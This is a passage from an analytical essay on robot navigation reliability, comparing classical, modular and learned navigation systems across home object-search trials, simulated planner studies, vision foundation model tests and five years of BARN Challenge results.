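A single policy's success rate therefore fell either from 77% to zero, in a very small test, or from 48% to 23%. The end-to-end approach did badly in both cases, but a reader who takes "77% to 23%" as one policy's drop will misjudge how well simulation predicted the result.

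Two other details complicate the comparison between simulation and reality. The other two systems improved in the homes even though the robot had only 200 steps there, compared with 500 in simulation. Gervet and colleagues also reclassified 157 of the modular system's 1,093 simulated searches from failures to successes, because the robot had reached a suitable object that the simulator's data didn't label. This correction raised the system's simulated success rate from 67% to 81%. The supplementary tables describe this check only for the modular system.

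### Why the end-to-end policy transferred badly

Gervet and colleagues attribute the end-to-end policy's weaker performance on real robots to the difference between simulated and real images. They measured this difference with a network that labels objects in images. A version trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on a standard accuracy measure in simulation and 0.10 on real images. A version trained on real photographs scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 in simulation. The end-to-end policy worked directly from images at every step, so errors could build up over a long search. The modular system's learned part took only the floor map as input, which looks much the same in a simulator and a real home. The system's designers could also swap in the version of the labelling network that suited real images.

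The four end-to-end versions fit this explanation. The version that did best in simulation had learned with the simulator's wide camera view and a labelling network trained on simulated images. Success in simulation fell from 77% to 71% after a change to the robot's narrower view, to 61% after a further change to a network trained on real photographs, and to 48% after a last stage of reinforcement learning was also left out. In the real home, the four versions succeeded zero, zero, one and three times out of ten. Those counts are too small to show that any single change helped, and even the difference between zero and three could easily be luck.

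Gervet and colleagues also didn't test an end-to-end policy that saw labelled images instead of colour ones, as they acknowledge, so the result doesn't separate the effect of having no planner from the effect of feeding raw images to a network trained in simulation. Janny and colleagues' end-to-end policy, which was trained with realistic motion, succeeded in 92.5% of its physical trials in a different set-up. That makes it hard to blame the lack of a planner alone.

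### How each system failed in the homes

The supplementary list of all 60 searches gives a cause for each classical and modular failure. Counting them produces this table.

| Cause | Classical | Modular |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy depth measurements | 3 | 3 |
| Reflection in a mirror or television | 3 | 2 |
| Object labelled wrongly or missed | 3 | 0 |
| Poor choice of where to search | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 6 |

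Depth errors caused six classical failures and five modular ones. Similar counts are expected, because both systems used the same depth camera, mapping software and planner. Better exploration can't fix these errors. When the robot approached a doorway at an angle, noise could fill the opening on the map and block off the room behind it. A mirror produced a second bed on the map where there should have been a wall. One television reflected the sensor's signal so badly that it never appeared on the map.

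The modular system's learned exploration policy seemed to help it find objects. The classical system tended to keep going in one direction until something blocked it, and in one home it failed to find either of two toilets in 200 steps. The modular system found one of them in 89 steps. It also had no labelling failures, while the classical system had three, although both used the same labelling network. The modular system may have seen the objects from better angles or been lucky.

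Simulation would have been a poor guide to these failures. In the simulator, wrong labels caused more than half of the modular system's failures, so an engineer who used it to decide what to repair would have started with the labelling network. Badly scanned floors that created false narrow passages caused most of the rest. Neither problem caused any of the system's failures in the homes. Five of the six real failures came from depth errors, which the simulator could not produce because it assumed perfect depth measurements.

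The list gives the steps and collisions in each of the end-to-end policy's runs, but not the causes of its 46 failures. In 18 of the failures, the robot had more than 20 collisions. In another eight, it used up its 200 steps without exceeding 20 collisions. The remaining 20 ended early with both counts within the limits, which under the rules should mean that the robot stopped and declared success too far from the object. Gervet and colleagues also describe runs in which the policy saw the object but failed to stop near it, and runs in which it kept returning to the same part of a kitchen. More time would not have changed the ranking, because even if the eight runs that only ran out of steps had all succeeded, the total would have been 22 of 60, or 37%.

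### What 60 searches leave open

Sixty searches are enough to distinguish a 23% success rate from 80% or 90%, but too few to distinguish 80% from 90%. The classical and modular systems had different outcomes in ten searches, with the classical system failing in eight and the modular system in two. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time.

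Rare failures are even harder to detect. A fault that ruins one search in 100 had a 55% chance of never appearing in the 60 searches. Six homes is also a small sample. A feature that always makes the robot fail could be present in 39% of homes and still have a 5% chance of being absent from all six. The classical system succeeded in all eight searches in one home but only six of 11 in another, so a different choice of homes could have changed its average noticeably.

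The modular system's 90% success rate is strong for a robot in an unfamiliar home, and Gervet and colleagues call the approach very reliable. But it is not reliable enough for a product, because a household robot that makes ten such trips a day would fail about once a day.

### Learning to drive or learning to tune the planner

In the homes, the two better systems used hand-built code for all their motion planning. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Local Motion Planning*, tested whether learning should replace the local planner or only adjust it.

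Xu and colleagues' end-to-end policy took a lidar scan and the direction to a point 1 m ahead on the global route, and set the robot's speed and turn rate five times a second. In their other method, parameter learning, the dynamic window approach still drove the robot, but a network adjusted its settings, such as the top speed and the inflation radius, once a second. They trained both methods with the same reinforcement learning algorithm on 10, 50 or 250 of the 300 simulated BARN courses, and tested them on 50 others, with 20 runs on each.

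After training on ten courses, the end-to-end policy finished those courses about 25 seconds faster than the planner with default settings, and its success rate was more than 6 percentage points higher. It failed badly on unseen courses. More training courses helped, but even with 250 it had the lowest success rate of the learned systems and far more close passes than the others. (The paper counts any approach within 30 cm as a collision.) Parameter learning generalised much better, and even with ten training courses its performance dropped only slightly on unseen ones.

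Three physical courses gave a similar result. Each system had three runs per course, and the times are averages over successful runs.

| Course | Planner with default settings | Learned settings, from a costmap | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 3, 26 s | 3 of 3, 12 s | 3 of 3, 11 s |
| Medium | 3 of 3, 30 s | 3 of 3, 15 s | 1 of 3, 15 s |
| Hard | 3 of 3, 54 s | 3 of 3, 19 s | 0 of 3 |

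The default planner took twice as long on the hard course as on the easy one, but it finished every run. The end-to-end policy kept its speed on the medium course but failed two of its three runs there. If rescuing the robot takes more than half a minute, the slow planner degrades more gracefully. With learned settings, the planner avoided most of the delay and still finished every run, but nine runs on three courses are too few to show that these settings are as safe as the defaults.

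This end-to-end policy was probably not a strong example of its kind. To keep the comparison fair, Xu and colleagues trained it with the settings of an earlier parameter-learning system, changing only how heavily it discounts later rewards. But settings that suit one approach may not suit the other, and they left the effect of the settings to future work. The policy also saw only the current scan, while the planner used a costmap built up over time. When Xu and colleagues gave the policy the costmap instead, it failed to learn to avoid obstacles at all, possibly because the map took too long to process for a policy making five decisions a second.

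### Five camera-based policies on two robots

Xu's policies learned from one family of box courses. Visual navigation models instead learn by behaviour cloning from many hours of driving by different robots, and then have to work on new robots in new places without further training. Before a run, a person drives the robot along the route while it stores photographs at intervals. The model then steers from one photograph to the next by comparing them with the robot's camera image, and has to detect when it has arrived.

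Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested five vision foundation models (GNM, ViNT, NoMaD, NaviBridger and CrossFormer) in *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*. A tracked robot with no collision protection drove along a straight 3.7 m corridor, around a 28 m office loop and across a snowy car park. A four-legged robot, whose own controller prevents collisions, climbed stairs and followed a 20 m route that ended at the third of several similar doors. The table covers the corridor, the office loop and the route with the doors.

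| Model | Collided, corridor | Collided, office loop | Declared arrival, doors | Average distance left, doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0 of 3 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 3 | 0.9 m |
| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 3.1 m |
| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 8.0 m |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 11.2 m |
| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | not tested | 5 of 5 | 10.6 m |

Three of the five models hit something in a short, straight corridor. Guerrier and colleagues conclude that the models capture geometry poorly and that their training data contain too few collisions and recoveries. This fits the theory of behaviour cloning, since careful human drivers rarely record recoveries. Some of NoMaD's collisions may also have been failures to stop, because the route ended at a cardboard box and NoMaD finished within about 60 cm of the goal on average without ever detecting that it had arrived.

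On the route with the doors, the legged robot's controller prevented collisions, but the models still got lost. NoMaD and CrossFormer signalled arrival on every run, with an average of 8 m and 10.6 m remaining, respectively. In the snow, ViNT also signalled arrival on all three runs, with an average of 10 m remaining on a 19 m route. GNM, the simplest in design of the five models, had an average of 1.1 m remaining.

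Guerrier and colleagues also added motion blur or sun flare to the stored corridor photographs but not to the live camera images, so the test resembles a route recorded in bad conditions more than a robot with a dirty lens. They tested only GNM and ViNT, the two models that had succeeded in the corridor with the unaltered photographs. Both got within about 20 to 60 cm of the goal on average, much as before, but across the two conditions GNM detected its arrival in only three of six runs and ViNT in five of six. A success measure based only on final distance would have missed these detection failures.

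With three to ten runs per course, even a perfect score is weak evidence of reliability. A model that fails 60% of the time has a 6% chance of completing three runs in a row. Guerrier and colleagues also did not test a hand-built system on these courses. A lidar planner would probably handle the corridor easily, but it is unclear how it would have done among the office furniture or in the snow.

### When the baseline decides the result

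A comparison is only as reliable as the weaker system's set-up. An example comes from *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026), which is mostly about detecting when a robot that follows written instructions has strayed from its route. Jeong, Zhu and colleagues also trained an obstacle-avoidance policy by reinforcement learning and compared it with four hand-built local planners, running 512 simulated robots at each of four distances.

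| Method | Success at 5 m | Success at 20 m | Collisions at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 92.2% | 83.9% | 14.5% |
| Artificial potential field | 60.5% | 39.3% | 8.8% |
| Timed elastic band | 65.6% | 31.1% | 59.4% |
| Dynamic window approach | 17.6% | 16.2% | 81.8% |
| Model predictive path integral control | 3.7% | 2.0% | 91.4% |

A potential field pulls the robot towards the goal and pushes it away from obstacles. Model predictive path integral control simulates many random variations of the planned commands and averages them, giving most weight to those that score best. Jeong and colleagues explain the results in the last two rows by saying that these planners look only a short way ahead and can't anticipate complicated layouts.

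That explanation is hard to square with how open the terrain was. The test area measured 60 by 60 m and contained 80 cylinders 0.5 m across and 60 walls measuring 1.5 by 0.75 m, with at least 2 m between obstacles. The robot was 0.9 m wide. Suppose it ignored the obstacles and drove straight at its goal, like Mishkin's blind agent. A cylinder would be in its way if it stood within a strip 1.4 m wide. For a wall, which is 1.43 m across on average when seen from a random direction, the strip is 2.33 m wide. The number of obstacles in the robot's way is therefore about

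$$\frac{80\times 1.40 + 60\times 2.33}{60\times 60} \approx 0.07 \text{ per metre}.$$

Over 5 m that is 0.35 obstacles on average, so the path would be clear at least 65% of the time. Over 20 m it would be clear about 25% of the time if the obstacles were scattered at random. These are rough estimates, and they assume that the robot already faces its goal. Even so, over 5 m the dynamic window approach and path integral control did far worse than a robot that ignored obstacles, and the other two planners only roughly matched it. A planner that does worse than ignoring obstacles is more likely to have a wrong setting or a faulty connection than to look too short a distance ahead.

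The effect of distance supports the same conclusion. The dynamic window approach had a success rate of 17.6% over 5 m and 16.2% over 20 m. If complicated layouts were the problem, longer trips should have been much harder. With the same risk in every 5 m stretch, the success rate would have fallen to 0.1% over 20 m. The method seems to have failed mostly near the start of a run, or from certain starting points and not others.

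The dynamic window approach also failed in an odd way in Jeong and colleagues' simulation, colliding in 76% to 83% of runs and rarely stalling. When it fails, it should typically get stuck, as it did on the BARN organisers' physical courses. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the default version finished all nine runs.

The paper details the learned policy's reward formula, network and training settings, but gives no robot outline, inflation radius, look-ahead time or cost weights for the four planners. One possible cause of the planners' poor results is the map, which enlarged obstacles by only 5 cm. This is harmless for a policy that learned to drive a wide robot with such a map, but a planner that expects the map to account for the robot's size would treat a 0.9 m robot as little more than a point. That explanation is a guess, and other faults could produce the same numbers. There may also be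 a mistake in the reporting, because the main text gives the dynamic window approach an average success rate of 24.1%, higher than its result at any of the four distances, and the outcomes for path integral control add up to only about 90%.

The test also gave these planners no global route, which normally supports them, only a map of the 6.4 m square around the robot and the direction to the goal. A run ended if the robot moved less than 20 cm in three seconds, which would cut short many recovery behaviours, such as spinning in place. This probably hurt the potential field most, since between a third and a half of its runs ended in a stall or timeout. The learned policy, meanwhile, had trained on terrain with the same numbers and types of obstacle as the test area.

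The figures for the dynamic window approach and path integral control therefore seem to reflect this set-up rather than the methods, so the comparison can't support the claim that the learned policy beats well-configured planners by 30 or 80 percentage points. The policy had still clearly learned to avoid obstacles of this kind, since it reached 84% of goals 20 m away, where driving blind would reach about a quarter.

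Needing expert tuning is arguably itself a weakness of hand-built planners. The 2025 BARN teams struggled with the same settings, and few robot buyers employ a specialist. But a comparison that uses an untuned planner needs to define "untuned", for example as the default settings of a maintained package with the correct robot dimensions. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the planner did badly because it is hard to tune or because someone integrated it incorrectly.

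The fairest design would probably report each system twice, once as supplied and once after both sides have had the same amount of time to tune on separate training courses. Mishkin and colleagues tuned their classical pipeline this way, setting its thresholds on the training buildings. Including the blind agent takes almost no extra work and would have immediately exposed the problem in Jeong and colleagues' test.

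### Steepness, severity, warning and recovery

These experiments partly answer the first of the four questions about graceful degradation, which is how steeply success falls as the task gets harder. Xu and colleagues tested three levels of difficulty, and Jeong and colleagues tested four distances. Nobody narrowed a gap centimetre by centimetre, so these experiments don't test the prediction that a planner with fixed padding will fail suddenly at a particular width.

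The list of searches from the six homes provides the best evidence on severity. The classical system averaged about 6 collisions per search, the modular system about 5 and the end-to-end policy about 15. A search could count as successful with up to 20 collisions, and only six of the modular system's 54 successes had none. Gervet and colleagues detected collisions with the lidar but didn't record how hard they were, so some may have been light touches. The hand-built parts could also lead to many collisions. Of the 120 classical and modular searches, the three with the most collisions (37, 30 and 25) all failed because a mirror or a television made the map wrong, and the robot kept driving into things.

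The studies provide only incidental evidence about warning signals. A robot that declares success in the wrong place gives its operator no reason to check on it. This seems to have happened in about a third of the end-to-end searches in the homes and on every run by two of Guerrier's models on the route with the doors. Mapping software that mistakes a reflection for open floor gives no warning either. Jeong and colleagues built a detector to add warnings to a policy that follows written instructions. In unfamiliar simulated buildings, it caught 42% of the runs that strayed, with false alarms on about 10% of normal runs.

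The evidence is thinnest on recovery. Mishkin and colleagues noticed that their classical agent backed out of dead ends, while the learned one often got stuck against an obstacle and stayed there, but they didn't count how often. Guerrier and colleagues ended each run at the first collision, so they couldn't observe recovery from collisions.

Gervet and colleagues could inspect the modular system's map to see what had gone wrong, and could replace its labelling network without retraining anything else. Changing the end-to-end policy's camera or labelling network meant retraining the policy, and its original imitation stage had taken three days on 128 graphics processors. The researchers did not repair any of the failures and repeat the searches, so it is unknown how many of the modular system's six failures a better depth filter would have prevented.

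## Five years of the BARN Challenge in tight obstacle courses

The BARN Challenge (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation) has taken place every year since 2022 at ICRA, a large robotics conference. Each team sets up its own system and wants to win, whereas researchers who compare two navigators usually know one of them better and may set up the other badly. Both hand-built and largely learned systems have won the challenge, using the same model of robot.

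### The robot, the courses and the rules

Every team programs a Jackal, a four-wheeled robot with a top speed of 2 m/s. Its 270-degree lidar leaves a blind spot behind it. According to the BARN Challenge website, all software in the finals has to run on the robot's own Intel i3 processor, without a graphics chip. The processor is enough for most hand-built planners but not for large neural networks.

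Teams qualify in simulation. They can practise on 300 public courses, each 5 m square, and generate more of the same kind. The organisers then run each entry ten times on each of 50 hidden courses. Only successful runs score, and faster ones score more. In 2022 and 2023, the formula gave no extra credit for finishing in less than four times the optimal time, so the maximum score was 0.25. Several teams came close to this maximum, so in 2024 the organisers lowered the threshold to twice the optimal time, which raised the maximum to 0.5.

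In the finals, each team makes five timed runs on each of three tight cardboard-box courses. The three fastest successful runs on each course count, so a perfect record is nine out of nine. Average time breaks ties.

The rules on tuning have changed almost every year. For 2022, Xiao and colleagues report, the organisers had planned to run the qualifying software unchanged, but none of it could finish a physical course without a collision. They gave each team 30 minutes to adjust its system before each course and another 30 for the timed runs. Both periods fell to 20 minutes in 2023. To discourage tuning in 2025, the organisers cut the set-up time to five minutes, without access to the course, and made teams drive the first course five times in a row with no adjustments. After three of the four teams failed every run, the organisers allowed tuning on the other two courses, but only after a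 cold trial. In 2026, all three courses began with a cold trial.

After a team completed all nine counted runs in 2023, the organisers made the turns sharper and the gaps smaller for 2024. In 2026 they made the courses longer and even tighter. Success rates from different years therefore can't be compared directly.

### Results from 2022 to 2026

The table lists all 21 finalists. The simulation scores come from the BARN Challenge leaderboard, where most of the older entries have been rescored under the current formula. The last column includes every timed run and cold trial in the published results, but the 2022 results include only the counted runs.

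| Year | Team | Method | Simulation (max. 0.5) | Counted runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | UT Austin | Hand-built | 0.4594 | 8 of 9 | – |
| | Virginia | Hand-built | 0.3256 | 4 of 9 | – |
| | Temple | Learned, with a hand-built recovery routine on two courses | 0.4039 | 2 of 9 | – |
| 2023 | KUL+FM (Leuven) | Hand-built | 0.4641 | 9 of 9 | 12 of 15 |
| | INVENTEC | Mixed | 0.4206 | 6 of 9 | 8 of 15 |
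| | Almeria | Hand-built | 0.4460 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 15 |
| | Virginia | Hand-built | 0.3475 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 15 |
| | UT Austin | Hand-built | Missing | 3 of 9 | 3 of 15 |
| | Temple | Learned | Missing | 0 of 9 | 0 of 15 |
| 2024 | LiCS-KI (KAIST) | Learned, with a hand-built safety check | 0.4762 | 6 of 9 | 10 of 15 |
| | MLDA_EEE (Nanyang) | Hand-built | 0.2476 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 15 |
| | AIMS (Hong Kong) | Hand-built | 0.4723 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 15 |
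| | EIT-NUS (Ningbo) | Not described | 0.3795 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 15 |
| 2025 | RRSL (Michigan Tech) | Hand-built | 0.3558 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 17 |
| | RobotiXX (George Mason) | Hand-built | 0.4873 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 16 |
| | Virginia | Hand-built | 0.3475 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 17 |
| | EW-Glab (Ewha) | Hand-built | 0.4736 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 17 |
| 2026 | IN2BOT (Beijing) | Hand-built | 0.4975 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 18 |
| | EW-Glab (Ewha) | Hand-built | 0.4880 | 5 of 9 | 7 of 18 |
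| | Team Robo (Nanyang) | Hand-built | 0.4515 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 18 |
| | UFAM + INDT (Brazil) | Hand-built | 0.4814 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 18 |

The best system with a learned driving policy came last in 2022, second in 2023 and first in 2024. No such system took part in the finals of 2025 or 2026, so hand-built systems took every place in those years without competing against learned ones.

Temple's 2022 entry is a well-known example of a learned policy that did well in simulation and badly in reality. It won the simulated qualifier under the old scoring formula, with 0.2415 out of 0.25, but finished last on the physical courses. The scoring explains part of this reversal. Under the current formula, which rewards speed more, UT Austin's entry, which won on the physical courses, would also have won the qualifier. But Temple's success rate also fell, from at least 483 of 500 simulated runs, the minimum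 consistent with its old score, to two of nine counted physical runs.

INVENTEC's 2023 system was the first learned system to do well in the finals. Its network was trained on random driving, with imaginary obstacles added around the recorded paths. Xiao and colleagues describe hand-built software that predicted the robot's next 20 steps and interrupted the network if any overlapped an obstacle. The robot then backed up the way it had come, 30 cm at a time. The lidar didn't cover the area behind the robot, so the software checked the way back against a map of obstacles the robot had already passed. INVENTEC completed all five runs on the first course, three on the second and none on the third, which was the tightest.

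### The learned winner of 2024

LiCS-KI won the following year with a network that had learned to copy the previous winner, KUL+FM. KUL+FM's planner considers 2,000 short manoeuvres, each with a fixed curve and speed. For each one, it works out the area that a slightly enlarged robot would sweep over the next second and places points every 2 cm along the edge of that area. It rejects the manoeuvre if the lidar detects anything closer to the robot than one of these points. The robot then drives a weighted average of the remaining manoeuvres, favouring those that end near the next point on its route. Because the planner uses only the current scan, an error in the robot's estimated position can't misplace an obstacle.

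In *LiCS*, Damanik, Jung and colleagues (2024) trained the copy on two collision-free runs of the KUL+FM planner through each of 234 simulated courses. During each run, they added random noise to the planner's speed and steering commands, so the robot kept drifting off course, but they recorded the commands the planner had intended. The recordings therefore show how to recover from a bad position, without the repeated labelling that DAgger requires.

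The network is a small transformer, a design that learns which parts of its input to relate to each other. It takes 720 lidar distances and the direction of a point on the route, and outputs a speed and a turn rate. On 66 courses it had not trained on, it succeeded in every run at a top speed of 1.4 m/s. Three older network designs trained on the same data succeeded in 85% to 88% of runs.

Damanik and colleagues also raised the top speed in steps, which makes this one of the few graded tests that include both a learned policy and a hand-built planner. The table gives success rates on the 66 courses, with three runs on each and a fixed route. The last column shows results for one of the organisers' baselines, an end-to-end policy trained by reinforcement learning.

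| Top speed | KUL+FM planner | LiCS | End-to-end baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s | 99.0% | 100.0% | 70.7% |
| 1.4 m/s | 99.5% | 98.0% | 75.3% |
| 1.6 m/s | 96.5% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| 1.8 m/s | 89.4% | 92.9% | 76.3% |
| 2.0 m/s | 78.3% | 87.4% | 78.8% |

At low speeds, the copy and its expert were about equally reliable. At 2 m/s, the copy failed in 13% of runs and the expert in 22%. Damanik and colleagues suggest that the noise in the demonstrations helped. Another possible reason is that they trained the network only on the expert's successful runs.

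The end-to-end baseline did best at 2 m/s, its training speed, and was less reliable at lower speeds. Lowering the speed limit for safety would have made it fail more often.

On 16 of the hardest courses, at 1.4 m/s, LiCS succeeded in 44 of 48 runs and its expert in only 30. This comparison may overstate LiCS's advantage. With the same top speed and global planner, the expert had failed only one of 198 runs on the 66 test courses, so its 18 failures here suggest that most of the 16 hard courses were probably among the 234 used to train LiCS. LiCS's training data would have included two successful runs on each of those.

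For the finals, the team added a hand-built safety check. It treats the robot as a rectangle of width $h$ and length $l$. If the robot is driving straight, it must have a clear strip of width $h$ ahead. If it is turning on a radius $R$, it sweeps a curved band between

$$R_i = R - \frac{h}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad R_o = \sqrt{\left(R+\frac{h}{2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{l}{2}\right)^2}.$$

If the lidar or the costmap shows an obstacle in that area, the check overrides the network, and the robot slows down, turns on the spot or backs up. The formula helps explain why tight corners are so difficult. A robot 40 cm wide and 50 cm long that turns on a radius of 50 cm sweeps a band 44 cm wide, and the extra 4 cm can be all the clearance available.

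The LiCS-KI team moved its network from the simulator to the real robot without retraining it. On the first two courses, the robot completed all ten runs in 27 to 40 seconds each. The next fastest team took 68 to 93 seconds. On the third course, which combined a narrow path with sharp turns, the robot failed all five runs. Damanik and colleagues say it often hit obstacles or got stuck at tight corners. The team could change the speed limits and the global planner's inflation radius, but had no quick way to change how the network handled corners.

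AIMS was the only team to complete the third course, succeeding in three of its five runs at about two minutes each. To reverse, its hand-built planner considered several positions behind the robot and preferred those that opened up the most ways forward. But AIMS failed all five runs on the second course, where LiCS-KI had no trouble. Xiao and colleagues suspect a bug caused by a mismatch in the size of the sensor data.

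It is still unclear whether LiCS-KI is better than KUL+FM, which it copies. KUL+FM did not compete in 2024, so the two never competed against each other on a physical course. LiCS-KI scored higher in simulation, 0.4762 to 0.4641, but in 2025 an entry called FSMT, the abbreviation for KUL+FM's method, scored 0.4878.

### The sim-to-real gap of hand-built systems

The 2026 finalists did extremely well in simulation. A run can earn at most 0.5, so IN2BOT's average of 0.4975 over 500 runs means that at least 498 succeeded. The table below shows the same calculation for the other finalists.

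| Team | Successes in 500 simulated runs | Successes in 18 physical runs |
|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | At least 498 | 7 |
| EW-Glab | At least 488 | 7 |
| Team Robo | At least 452 | 3 |
| UFAM + INDT | At least 482 | 0 |
| All four | At least 1,920 of 2,000 (96%) | 17 of 72 (24%) |

None of these four teams used machine learning, so hand-built systems can also lose most of their success rate between simulation and reality, as the end-to-end policies did in the six real homes. KKato, another team with a hand-built system, isn't in the table because it couldn't get its software running on the physical robots and withdrew. It had come third in the qualifier with a score of 0.4856.

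Some of this drop comes from harder courses rather than errors in the simulator. The simulated courses range from fairly open to very dense, while the physical ones are all tight. This difference could matter a lot. When Damanik and colleagues moved the KUL+FM planner to the 16 hardest simulated courses, its success rate fell from 99.5% to 62.5%. The rest could come from sensor noise, wheel slip, delays and faulty software, but the contest doesn't separate these causes. A better test would be to build one of the simulated courses out of boxes and run the same software on both versions.

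LiCS-KI's success rate dropped less in 2024, from at least 477 of 500 simulated runs (95%) to 10 of 15 physical ones (67%). Excluding its three cold trials, which had no equivalent in 2024, IN2BOT succeeded in 7 of 15 physical runs. The difference between 10 and 7 could easily be chance, and the 2026 courses were harder. Xiao and colleagues had a person drive each 2026 course by remote control, and IN2BOT's counted successes took about five times as long on average. IN2BOT won by driving slowly and getting through, whereas LiCS-KI had been the fastest finalist in 2024.

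Physical results don't always follow the order of the simulation scores either. In 2025 RRSL won the finals after coming seventh in the qualifier with 0.3558. That score doesn't imply frequent crashes, since a robot that finished every simulated course in 2.8 times the optimal time would get the same score. In Damanik and colleagues' tests, the formula ranked a faster system above a more reliable one. With a global planner and a top speed of 1.4 m/s, the end-to-end baseline succeeded in 72% of runs and scored 0.36. The dynamic window approach succeeded in 82% but took more than three times as long and scored 0.22.

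### Tuning on site

After the 2026 finals, Xiao and colleagues argued that hand-built systems had again taken every place because such tight courses demand very precise driving. In their view, classical systems suit this task because they are robust, because engineers can explain, check and debug what they do, and above all because engineers can fine-tune them. The 17 successes in 72 runs seem inconsistent with robustness, but the point about tuning has more support.

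At the first contest, in 2022, UT Austin spent about 20 minutes of each 30-minute session adjusting settings until its robot could get through. It then made three careful runs and used the remaining time for faster ones, most of which crashed. The team had also written tools that showed what the software was doing, which made failures easier to diagnose. Temple could not retrain its policy on site, so the team wrote a recovery routine that turned the robot towards open space whenever it got too close to an obstacle. This helped in some places, but Xiao and colleagues report that the team couldn't find one set of parameters that rescued the robot everywhere without sometimes causing new problems.

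Temple's 2023 entry suggests what can happen without tuning. The team couldn't travel, so the organisers ran its qualifying software as submitted, and it failed all 15 runs. However, hand-built systems also needed tuning that year. KUL+FM kept its local planner as it had been in simulation, but gradually reduced the inflation in its global planner to stop narrow passages from closing on the map. INVENTEC tuned its recovery behaviours but not its network. LiCS-KI did much the same in 2024, tuning its speed limits and inflation radius. A learned system can therefore be tuned only in its hand-built parts, if it has any.

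The order of the 2026 results gives a rough idea of how much tuning helped. IN2BOT succeeded in one of its nine earliest attempts (the cold trial and first two timed runs on each course) and in six of its nine later ones. The pattern is weaker for the other teams. EW-Glab did well on the second course from the start, with the year's only successful cold trial, and UFAM + INDT never succeeded. On the 2025 and 2026 courses that began with a cold trial, robots succeeded in 2 of 20 cold trials and 24 of the 99 recorded runs that followed. If tuning made no difference and every run had a 24% chance of success, two or fewer successes in 20 would still occur about one time in nine.

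The best record without tuning also belongs to a hand-built system. In 2025, RRSL completed all five runs on the first course without tuning, then passed the untuned trial on the second. Overall, it succeeded in six of its seven untuned runs, while all the other finalists of 2025 and 2026 together succeeded in one of 33. RRSL had tuned its fuzzy controller systematically before the contest, so its advantage may have come more from careful preparation than from quick repairs during the event. When it was allowed to tune, it succeeded in only three of ten runs, although these were on the two harder courses.

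Repairs between contests also affect results. EW-Glab completed one of 17 runs in 2025, when its planner had trouble with narrow gaps. By 2026 the team had added guidance points that pull the planned path away from obstacles, and it completed seven of 18 runs on harder courses. But another year of work doesn't always improve results. UT Austin went from eight counted successes in 2022 to three in 2023. LiCS-KI switched from imitation to reinforcement learning for 2025, hoping for better results on the real robot, and its simulation score dropped slightly, from 0.4762 to 0.4611.

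### Other explanations for the results

The contest is small, and chance and circumstances affect who takes part. The organisers invited eight teams to the 2025 finals, but only four could attend. LiCS-KI would have brought the only learned system, but a member who travelled to Atlanta fell ill. All four finalists in 2024 came from Asia, which the organisers put down partly to the cost of travelling to Japan. Teams also choose their methods knowing the rules, so a 20-minute limit on tuning probably attracts systems that people can tune in that time.

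The entries are also not independent, because the organisers publish the winners' software and later teams build on it. In 2024 LiCS-KI copied KUL+FM's planner, and AIMS borrowed its idea of planning directly from the lidar scan. The last two winners both used fuzzy logic with a method based on the vector field histogram. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that fuzzy logic is especially suited to such courses, but two wins are weak evidence.

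Counting only the best three of five runs can inflate a success rate considerably. A robot with a 50% chance of success on each run would on average succeed in 2.3 of its three counted runs, or 76%. Counting every run can lower the rate, because teams take more risks once they have three good results. KUL+FM's two failures on the last course in 2023 both came from trying to go faster, so its 12 successes in 15 runs understate how reliable the robot was at the slower speed.

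Radio interference may have decided the ranking in 2026. Crowds at a nearby robot racing contest disrupted the wireless connection that teams used to adjust settings and send goals to the robot. Before the third course, EW-Glab had completed seven runs and IN2BOT four. IN2BOT then had no interruptions on the third course and completed three runs. EW-Glab's session took place during one of the racing semi-finals, and it couldn't connect for most of that time and failed every attempt. The totals are also limited evidence about tuning, since the interference gave some teams much less opportunity to tune than others.

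Finally, the task tests only geometric navigation. Lidar detects cardboard easily, so the planner's assumption that every obstacle is detected almost always holds. The courses have no glass, stairs or people, and the robot doesn't have to recognise anything. The organisers say that camera-based, off-road and social navigation may suit learning better. In 2025 they added moving obstacles after the box courses, but most robots never reached that stage, and the 2026 courses were static again. The challenge therefore leaves out most of the surprises a robot would meet in a building.

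### Graceful degradation or quick repair

Every run includes tight gaps, so the results from physical runs give some indication of how often systems fail at them, but not of how often they would fail in ordinary use. Most hand-engineered systems failed more often than they succeeded, even after tuning.

Success often fell abruptly on the third course. LiCS-KI dropped from five out of five to zero, and Almeria's hand-built system dropped from four out of five to zero in 2023. Six of the 14 hand-built entries from 2023 to 2026 completed the third course at least once, but none of the three learned or mixed entries did. If those three had the same chance of completing it as the hand-built entries, there would still be about a one in five chance that all three failed, so this is only weak evidence that learned systems cope worse with the tightest courses.

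The published tables mark every failure with the same X, whether the robot knocked over a box or stopped safely in front of it. Readers therefore can't tell whose failures were milder, or whether the robot gave any warning. Recording both for each failure would take the organisers little extra work, and the contest would reveal much more about graceful degradation.

An engineer standing beside a hand-built robot can sometimes get a failing system working within half an hour, which is how IN2BOT and UT Austin both won. This kind of recovery is useful in a warehouse, where one visit from an engineer can fix a problem the robot would otherwise meet every day. It is much less useful for a delivery robot that faces a new gap on its own. The cold trials are a better guide to how that robot would do, and hand-built systems other than RRSL did very badly in them.

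No team with a learned system has yet attempted a cold trial, meaning a run on a new course without first tuning the system there. In 2024, LiCS-KI succeeded on its first timed run on two courses, but each run followed 20 minutes of set-up on the finished course. The BARN Challenge website links to the software of the top three teams from every year, so the organisers could run LiCS-KI and the hand-built winners on one new course without tuning any of them.

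## Records from long deployments and incident reports

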